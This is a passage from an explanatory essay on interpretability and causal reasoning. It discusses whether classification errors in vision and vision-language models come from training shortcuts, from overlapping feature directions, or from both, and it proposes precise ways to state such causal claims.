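The strongest link between overlap and errors comes from models that pass image vectors to a language model. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied three of them, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. To find the direction for a concept, such as red or red square, they averaged the model's activity on images that contained it and subtracted the overall average. They then replaced concept $A$ with concept $B$ by changing the activity $h$ to

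$$h'=h-(h^\top v_A)v_A+(h^\top v_A)v_B,$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two directions, scaled to length one. On photographs, this made the models report the new colour in 84.7% to 95.7% of cases. Replacing whole combinations, such as a red square with a blue triangle, succeeded 78.1% of the time in Qwen, 75.3% in Gemma and 35.9% in InternVL.

The team then showed the models images of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular combination, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image, they calculated the similarity between the target's direction and the closest direction among the other shapes. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. For example, a model shown a purple star and a blue heart could report a purple heart.

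These results support the explanation that combinations interfere with each other, but not that the models have too few dimensions to keep them apart. The team used only 36 combinations, and the models' vectors have more than 3,500 dimensions. The directions overlap because combinations that share a colour or a shape have similar vectors, as in the example at the start of this section.

The correlations don't show that the overlap causes the errors. A purple star looks more like a purple heart than a green square does, so visual similarity could both make the task harder and bring the directions closer together. An image with 40 shapes is also more likely to contain a close match than one with two, so crowding may explain part of the pattern. The correlations are also between averages over groups of images, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for individual images.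 Steering shows that the models use the directions, but replacing red with blue doesn't change how much the two directions overlap, so it can't test the effect of that overlap.

Another of their experiments gives some evidence that geometry matters beyond visual similarity. When the models had to choose the colour most similar to a target, the similarity of the concept directions predicted the models' confidence better (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) than distance on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66). But both predicted which colour the models chose about equally well, and the task didn't require binding.

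### Training and geometry as successive steps

CLIP's training objective and its geometry are two steps in one explanation of the confusion. Matching web images to their captions rarely requires the correct pairing of colours and objects, so training doesn't push the image and text encoders to represent these pairings in the same way. As a result, their vectors match on which colours and shapes are present but not on how they are paired. Adding reordered captions to the training changes what the objective requires, while multiplying the text vectors by a matrix repairs the mismatch between the vectors.

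The two explanations would conflict if CLIP's geometry prevented it from learning which colour belongs to which object, whatever data it was trained on. The small models trained by Uselis and colleagues are evidence against this in synthetic scenes. A shortage of dimensions would be a separate cause, and researchers could check for it with the widening test proposed for the whale error. If the shortcut is the main cause, training on captions that make the colour-object pairings matter should help more than widening the vectors.

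But better captions may not be enough. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch, some entirely on captions that described spatial relations, and further trained others on 256,000 image-caption pairs. With ordinary captions, the models still couldn't reliably tell left from right. If the same is true of colours, the shortcut could explain how CLIP came to ignore which colour belongs to which object, even though removing the shortcut from the training data wouldn't fix the error. NegCLIP's eight-point gain on attributes suggests that training can help more with attributes than with left and right, but NegCLIP still chose the wrong caption 29% of the time.

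## How to state causes when both mechanisms are at work

The claim that training captions caused CLIP's colour errors could be correct about how the errors arose but misleading about how to fix them. Writers can make a causal claim easier to check by stating which change would have prevented the error.

This idea is central to interventionism, a view of causation reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. On this view, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward gives four conditions for a change to count as the right kind:

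- The change alone sets the value of X, replacing whatever normally sets it.
- It affects Y only through X.
- Nothing that brings about the change affects Y by another route.
- Y's other causes stay as they were.

Giving patients a drug can break the second condition, because the experience of being treated may help them recover even if the drug does nothing.

The effect of X on Y is the difference between Y at one value of X and Y at another, in stated circumstances. In the small bird network, image C shows a landbird on land with a glassy sheen. For this image, "superposition caused the error" becomes "with the water readout in place, changing the overlap between water and sheen from 0.6 to 0 would change the answer from waterbird to landbird". The circumstances matter because the same change would make no difference without the water readout.

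### Four causal structures

An artifact in the training photographs, an overlap between feature directions, and an error on a test image can be related in at least four ways. In every case in the table, the error occurs when the artifact and the overlap are both present, and not when both are absent.

| Structure | Artifact without the overlap | Overlap without the artifact | What we can say |
|---|---|---|---|
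| Mediation | correct | error | The artifact caused the error by making the directions overlap. |
| Interaction | correct | correct | The error needed both the artifact and the overlap. |
| Overdetermination | error | error | Either the artifact or the overlap would have been enough. |
| Common cause | error | correct | The artifact caused the overlap and the error, but the overlap didn't cause the error. |

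Mediation and common cause also require that the artifact produced the overlap. If it didn't, the same results mean that the overlap alone caused the error, as in image B (a landbird next to the post), or that the shortcut alone caused it, as in image A (a landbird on water).

Removing causes one at a time can't distinguish mediation from interaction. In both cases, the error disappears if researchers remove the overlap, and also if they remove the artifact along with any overlap it produced. To tell the two apart, they have to create the overlap in a network trained without the artifact and see whether the error occurs.

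*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that interpretability researchers who test one component at a time systematically overlook causes when an effect is overdetermined. Geneticists deal with backup genes by disabling one gene and then varying the other. We could do the same for image D, a landbird on water next to the post, by deleting the water readout first. Changing the overlap from 0.6 to 0 would then correct the answer, which it wouldn't do in the original network.

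Overlap can look harmful when it isn't if a common cause produces both the overlap and the errors. Suppose that pairing waterbirds with water in the training photographs makes a network count water as evidence of a waterbird and also gives water and waterbird shape an overlap of 0.2. A landbird on water then scores 1.2, or 1.0 without the overlap. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, so the network calls it a waterbird. Networks trained with a stronger pairing might have more overlap and more errors, even though reducing the overlap would correct none of them. The weak correlation that Aravindan and colleagues found in CLIP could also have a common cause, such as visual similarity.

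### Mediation and interaction together

An artifact can cause an error through an overlap that is harmful only because of another effect of the same artifact. Suppose the artifact makes the bird network rely on water and also pushes the sheen direction towards the water direction. The error on image C then occurs only if both effects are present.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes a similar case. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only if the patient takes aspirin. The natural direct effect is the effect of taking the drug but no more aspirin than the patient would take without it. The patient wouldn't recover, so this effect is zero. The natural indirect effect is the effect of going without the drug but taking the aspirin that the drug would have led to. If aspirin alone doesn't cure the disease, this effect is zero too.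 Both effects are then zero even though the drug cures the patient.

A formula from epidemiology accounts for the missing effect. Let $a$ be 1 if the training data contain the artifact and $m$ be 1 if the directions overlap, with 0 otherwise. $Y_{am}$ is 1 if the network gets the image wrong under those conditions. $M_1$ and $M_0$ record whether the overlap arises with and without the artifact. If we write $I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$ for the interaction, the artifact's total effect on the image is

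$$(Y_{10}-Y_{00}) + I\,M_0 + I\,(M_1-M_0) + (Y_{01}-Y_{00})(M_1-M_0).$$

The first term is the artifact's effect without any overlap. The next is its interaction with an overlap that would have arisen anyway, followed by its interaction with an overlap that it produced. The last is the effect of that overlap by itself. If the overlap arises only with the artifact, the four images have these values:

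| Image | Artifact alone | Interaction with an existing overlap | Interaction with an overlap it produced | That overlap alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The −1 for image D stops the formula from counting one error twice.

If the layer is so crowded that the overlap arises with or without the artifact, the 1 for image C moves to the column for an existing overlap. The totals for images B and D fall to 0, because the overlap would cause both errors anyway. The network's final weights could be identical in the two cases, so we couldn't tell from them whether the artifact produced the overlap. To find out, we would have to train networks without the artifact.

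Results on real bird photographs give a rough estimate of an indirect effect. To apply Pearl's second question to a network, we would keep the layers that the artifact produced and train the rest on balanced photographs. Retraining only the last layer does roughly this. For Ahsan and colleagues' AlexNet, worst-group accuracy was 52 points lower after ordinary training than after training on balanced groups, and retraining the last layer recovered all but 15 of those points. By these figures, the artifact's effect on the earlier layers accounts for about 15 points of the loss. But that effect includes every change in those layers, not just overlap, and the balanced training and last-layer retraining may have differed in other ways, such as the amount of data.

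Testing each link in a chain separately isn't enough to establish mediation, because X can affect M, and M can affect Y, without X affecting Y. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* lists this as another problem for interpretability research. Suppose removing the artifact lowers the overlap between the post and waterbird shape from 0.6 to 0.52. Removing the overlap completely would correct image B, but 0.52 is still above the threshold, so removing the artifact doesn't correct the image.

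### What share of 100 errors is due to superposition?

Suppose the small bird network makes 100 errors, of which 40 are like image A, 10 like image B, 30 like image C and 20 like image D. Removing the shortcut fixes the 70 A and C errors. Removing the overlap fixes the 40 B and C errors. These totals add up to 110 because we have counted the 30 C errors twice and left out the 20 D errors.

Epidemiologists are used to causes whose percentages add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and call each condition in it a component cause. In their invented example, people who smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 without smoking and 4 without alcohol, so smoking accounts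 for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%. Some cases need both, and these count towards both percentages.

In these terms, the error on image C has one sufficient cause with three components: the sheen, the overlap and the reliance on water. The error on image D has two sufficient causes. One consists of the water and the network's reliance on it, and the other of the post and its overlap with waterbird shape.

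We can force the shares to add up to 100 by removing the causes one at a time and crediting each with the errors its removal fixes. If we remove the shortcut first, it gets 70 and the overlap gets 30. If we remove the overlap first, it gets 40 and the shortcut gets 60. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages the two orders, giving 65 to the shortcut and 35 to the overlap.

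That average is a convention rather than a finding about the network. It assigns half of every C error and half of every D error to each cause, although no C error would have occurred with only one of the causes. Another reasonable convention would report 40 errors for the shortcut alone, 10 for the overlap alone and 50 that involve both.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 article about genes and environment (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), the biologist Richard Lewontin explained why such shares can be meaningless. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. We can likewise count how many of the A and B errors each cause produced, but the C errors needed both causes, as the second wall needed both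 bricks and mortar.

Lewontin also pointed out that dividing variation between causes gives a result that holds only for the population studied. Likewise, the division of the 100 errors holds only for the photographs tested. If those photographs contained no wet roofs or other glassy surfaces, the 30 C errors would disappear, leaving 70. With no change to the network, removing the shortcut would then fix 40 of the 70 errors, or 57%, down from 70%. Removing the overlap would fix 10, or 14%, down from 40%, and the overlap's Shapley share would fall from 35% to 29%.

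The cause that researchers identify also depends on which networks they compare. Rothman and Greenland describe two farmers whose fowl get yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. The other keeps only that strain, feeds some of the birds white corn and concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Researchers could disagree about image C in the same way. A team that trained networks of different widths on the same photographs would blame the overlap, while a team that trained networks of the same width on different photographs would blame the shortcut.

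### The two-by-two experiment

To test both causes, researchers could train four kinds of network, with the artifact present or removed and with a narrow or a wide layer, and test them all on the same images. If an error occurs with the artifact and a narrow layer, but not when the artifact is removed and the layer is wide, the results from the other two kinds can be matched to the table of four structures. The wide layer with the artifact represents the artifact without the overlap, and the narrow layer without the artifact represents the reverse.

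If all four kinds of network get an image wrong, neither change fixes the error, and the image may be blurred or mislabelled. If one change fixes an error but making both changes brings it back, at least one of them has a side effect. For example, removing the artifact may have left too few photographs for the wide network to learn from.

Researchers should report results image by image, because different mixes of errors can produce the same totals. Of the 100 errors above, 30 remain after removing the shortcut, 60 after removing the overlap and 0 after removing both. A network with 60 A errors, 30 B errors, 10 C errors and no D errors would give the same totals and the same Shapley shares, 65 and 35. From the totals, we can only tell that C errors outnumber D errors by 10.

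Retraining raises another difficulty because networks trained from different random starting points make different mistakes. Suppose the network gets an image wrong in every run of the original setup, in half the runs after either change alone, and in none after both. The shortcut alone may have caused the error in half the original runs and the overlap alone in the rest. Or either may have been enough in half the runs, while both were needed in the other half. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show that the same ambiguity arises with only two people and two exposures. Editing one trained network avoids this ambiguity because researchers can test the changes separately and together on the same weights.

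Neither way of retraining the network is a clean intervention in Woodward's sense. Widening a layer changes what the network can learn as well as how much its features overlap. For instance, a wider network might learn to recognise webbed feet and rely less on water. With strong weight decay, it might not use the extra dimensions.

Removing the artifact can also change which directions overlap, because the overlap depends partly on correlations in the data. If balancing the photographs also separates the directions for water and waterbird shape, the narrow network trained without the artifact no longer has the overlap it is supposed to have.

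These side effects can make an error with a single cause look as if it needed both. Suppose the shortcut alone causes an error, but widening the layer also reduces the network's reliance on the shortcut. Then either widening the layer or balancing the data fixes the error, as if the shortcut and the overlap had caused it together. The same happens if the overlap alone causes the error and balancing the data removes the overlap. A finding that an error "needed both" is therefore more suspect than the other results.

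Researchers should measure both overlap and reliance on the cue in all four kinds of network, to check that each intervention changed only what it was meant to change. They could also penalize overlap between two chosen directions during training, which is more targeted than widening the whole layer. They would still need to check that the penalty hadn't changed which cues the network used or moved the overlap to other features.

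Edits to a trained network come closer to meeting Woodward's conditions, but they don't show how the network came to be that way. Researchers can delete the water readout to test whether this network's answer depends on it. To find out whether training on different photographs would have produced a network without that readout, they would have to retrain. A full explanation of image C would need both the edits and the retraining.

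### Why this error and not another?

Many disagreements about causes arise because people are answering different questions. The question "Why did the network call this bird a waterbird?" doesn't specify what to compare the error with, and the answer depends on the comparison.

The error on image C has three compatible explanations, each answering a different question. If we ask why the network gets this photograph wrong but not one of the same landbird without the sheen, the cause is the sheen, since the weights are the same in both cases. If we ask why this network makes the error but a wider one trained on the same photographs doesn't, the cause is the overlap, provided that widening changed nothing else that matters. If we ask why a network of the same width trained on balanced photographs gets it right, the cause is the shortcut, provided that the overlap stayed the same.

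The wrong label can also be part of the comparison. In the photograph of a grey whale with a small baseball pasted in, the baseball explains why the network answered "shark" instead of "whale". Its small size explains why the network answered "shark" instead of "baseball".

The distinction also matters for the attacks on Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, where overlap helped predict the form of an attack but reducing overlap did little to prevent successful attacks. Overlap can therefore be a good explanation of why a particular attack suppressed the horse score, but a poor one of why the network can be fooled at all.

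### Can evidence rule out one of the mechanisms?

Anyone who says both mechanisms contributed to an error should specify whether they mean interaction or overdetermination. In an interaction, removing either cause fixes the error, while in overdetermination each cause is enough by itself, so removing only one doesn't. Without this distinction, "both mechanisms contributed" fits any result. If removing the shortcut fixes the error, the shortcut contributed, and if it doesn't, perhaps the overlap was enough by itself.

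Once someone has named the cue and the overlapping features, evidence can also rule out either mechanism for a particular error. The following results would rule out the shortcut:

- The cue didn't predict the label in the training data.
- Removing the cue's effect on the score never changes the answer, whether or not the overlap is in place.

These would rule out superposition:

- No decoder can separate the two features, so the layer has merged them. A lack of dimensions might still be to blame, but the error wouldn't come from two stored features interfering.
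- Removing the interference between the features never changes the answer, whether or not the shortcut is in place.

The words "whether or not" are needed for errors like image D, where removing one cause makes no difference until the other is gone. Under these tests, the evidence rules out superposition for the 40 A errors and the shortcut for the 10 B errors, so attributing all 100 errors to both causes would be wrong for half of them.

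In real networks, such results would rule out only the cue and the overlap that researchers tested. Another cue might have caused the same error, or the features might overlap in an earlier layer. A claim that *some* shortcut and *some* overlap contributed is therefore almost impossible to refute. Nearly every fallible classifier has a shortcut under Li and colleagues' broad definition, and most large networks probably have some overlapping features.

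### Rewriting three published claims

In the abstract of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be a major factor in adversarial examples, or even "the primary cause". "Primary" implies a ranking of causes, which can depend on how we divide the joint cases and which images we test. The claim also goes beyond the evidence from ResNet-18, where Gorton and Lewis intervened on robustness and not on superposition. A more precise version would be:

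In small autoencoders, making features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability to attack. In ResNet-18, adversarial training increased robustness and reduced a proxy for superposition. It is unknown whether reducing superposition alone would make ResNet-18 more robust.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "can be used to explain" why adversarial examples exist. Read alone, this could mean that superposition does explain the adversarial examples found in practice. But they also said they were hesitant to speculate about how far it is responsible for those, and noted that there are compelling theories that don't involve it. The claim and the hesitation fit in one statement:

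Superposition can make a small network vulnerable to attack. In our toy models, vulnerability rose and fell with the number of features stored per dimension. We don't know how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in networks that people use.

Stevinson and colleagues' work has also appeared under the title *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). "Leverage" fits their evidence better than "are caused by" would, since it concerns how attacks work rather than why networks are vulnerable. But the title gives no conditions, and the effect depended heavily on width:

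In vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final scores, the overlaps between class directions helped predict how an attack would affect other classes. On CIFAR-10, the predictions were much better when this layer had two dimensions than when it had ten, but widening it did little to protect the networks from attack.

All three rewrites are longer and less striking than the originals, which is a disadvantage in a title or an abstract. But readers can tell from the rewrites which experiment would count against each claim.

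### Model sentences

For a single error, the sentence should name the change that would have corrected it and what stays the same:

- "The network called this landbird a waterbird because it counts water as evidence. Removing the overlap between features wouldn't have changed the answer." (Image A)
- "The network mistook the post for a waterbird because their directions overlap. It would have made the same mistake without relying on water." (Image B)
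- "The sheen raised the water readout, and the network counts water as evidence. Removing either the overlap or the reliance on water would have corrected the answer." (Image C)
- "Both the water and the post pushed the score above the threshold, and each would have been enough without the other." (Image D)

Researchers who have tested only one change should report only its effect. "Deleting the water readout corrected this error" is useful on its own. Adding "so superposition wasn't involved" would be wrong for image C.

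Researchers reporting error rates should give the result of each change alone and of both together: "Of these 100 errors, removing the shortcut corrects 70, removing the overlap corrects 40, and removing both corrects all 100." If they tracked individual images, they can add that 30 errors needed both causes and that either cause alone would have produced another 20. They should avoid "70% of the errors are due to the shortcut", because many readers will assume that the other 30% are due to something else.

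A claim about whole models should describe the networks being compared and the range tested. Park and colleagues' results support this claim: "When we raised the reliability of the texture in training from 75% to 100%, the share of answers that followed a conflicting texture rose from 29.3% to 85.5%, averaged over classifiers trained on six fixed pretrained networks and on raw pixels." The claim shouldn't mention superposition, because the experiment didn't measure or change any overlap.

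To make a claim about both mechanisms, researchers would need all four kinds of network from the two-by-two experiment. With invented numbers, such a claim might read: "With the narrow layer, the artifact raised the error rate for landbirds on water from 5% to 40%. With the wide layer, it raised the rate from 4% to 15%. Reliance on water was about the same at both widths, but the overlap was smaller in the wide layer." The artifact adds 35 percentage points in the narrow network and 11 in the wide one, so widening removes 24 points of its effect. If the researchers hadn't measured reliance on water, they could attribute those 24 points to the extra width, but not to reduced superposition.
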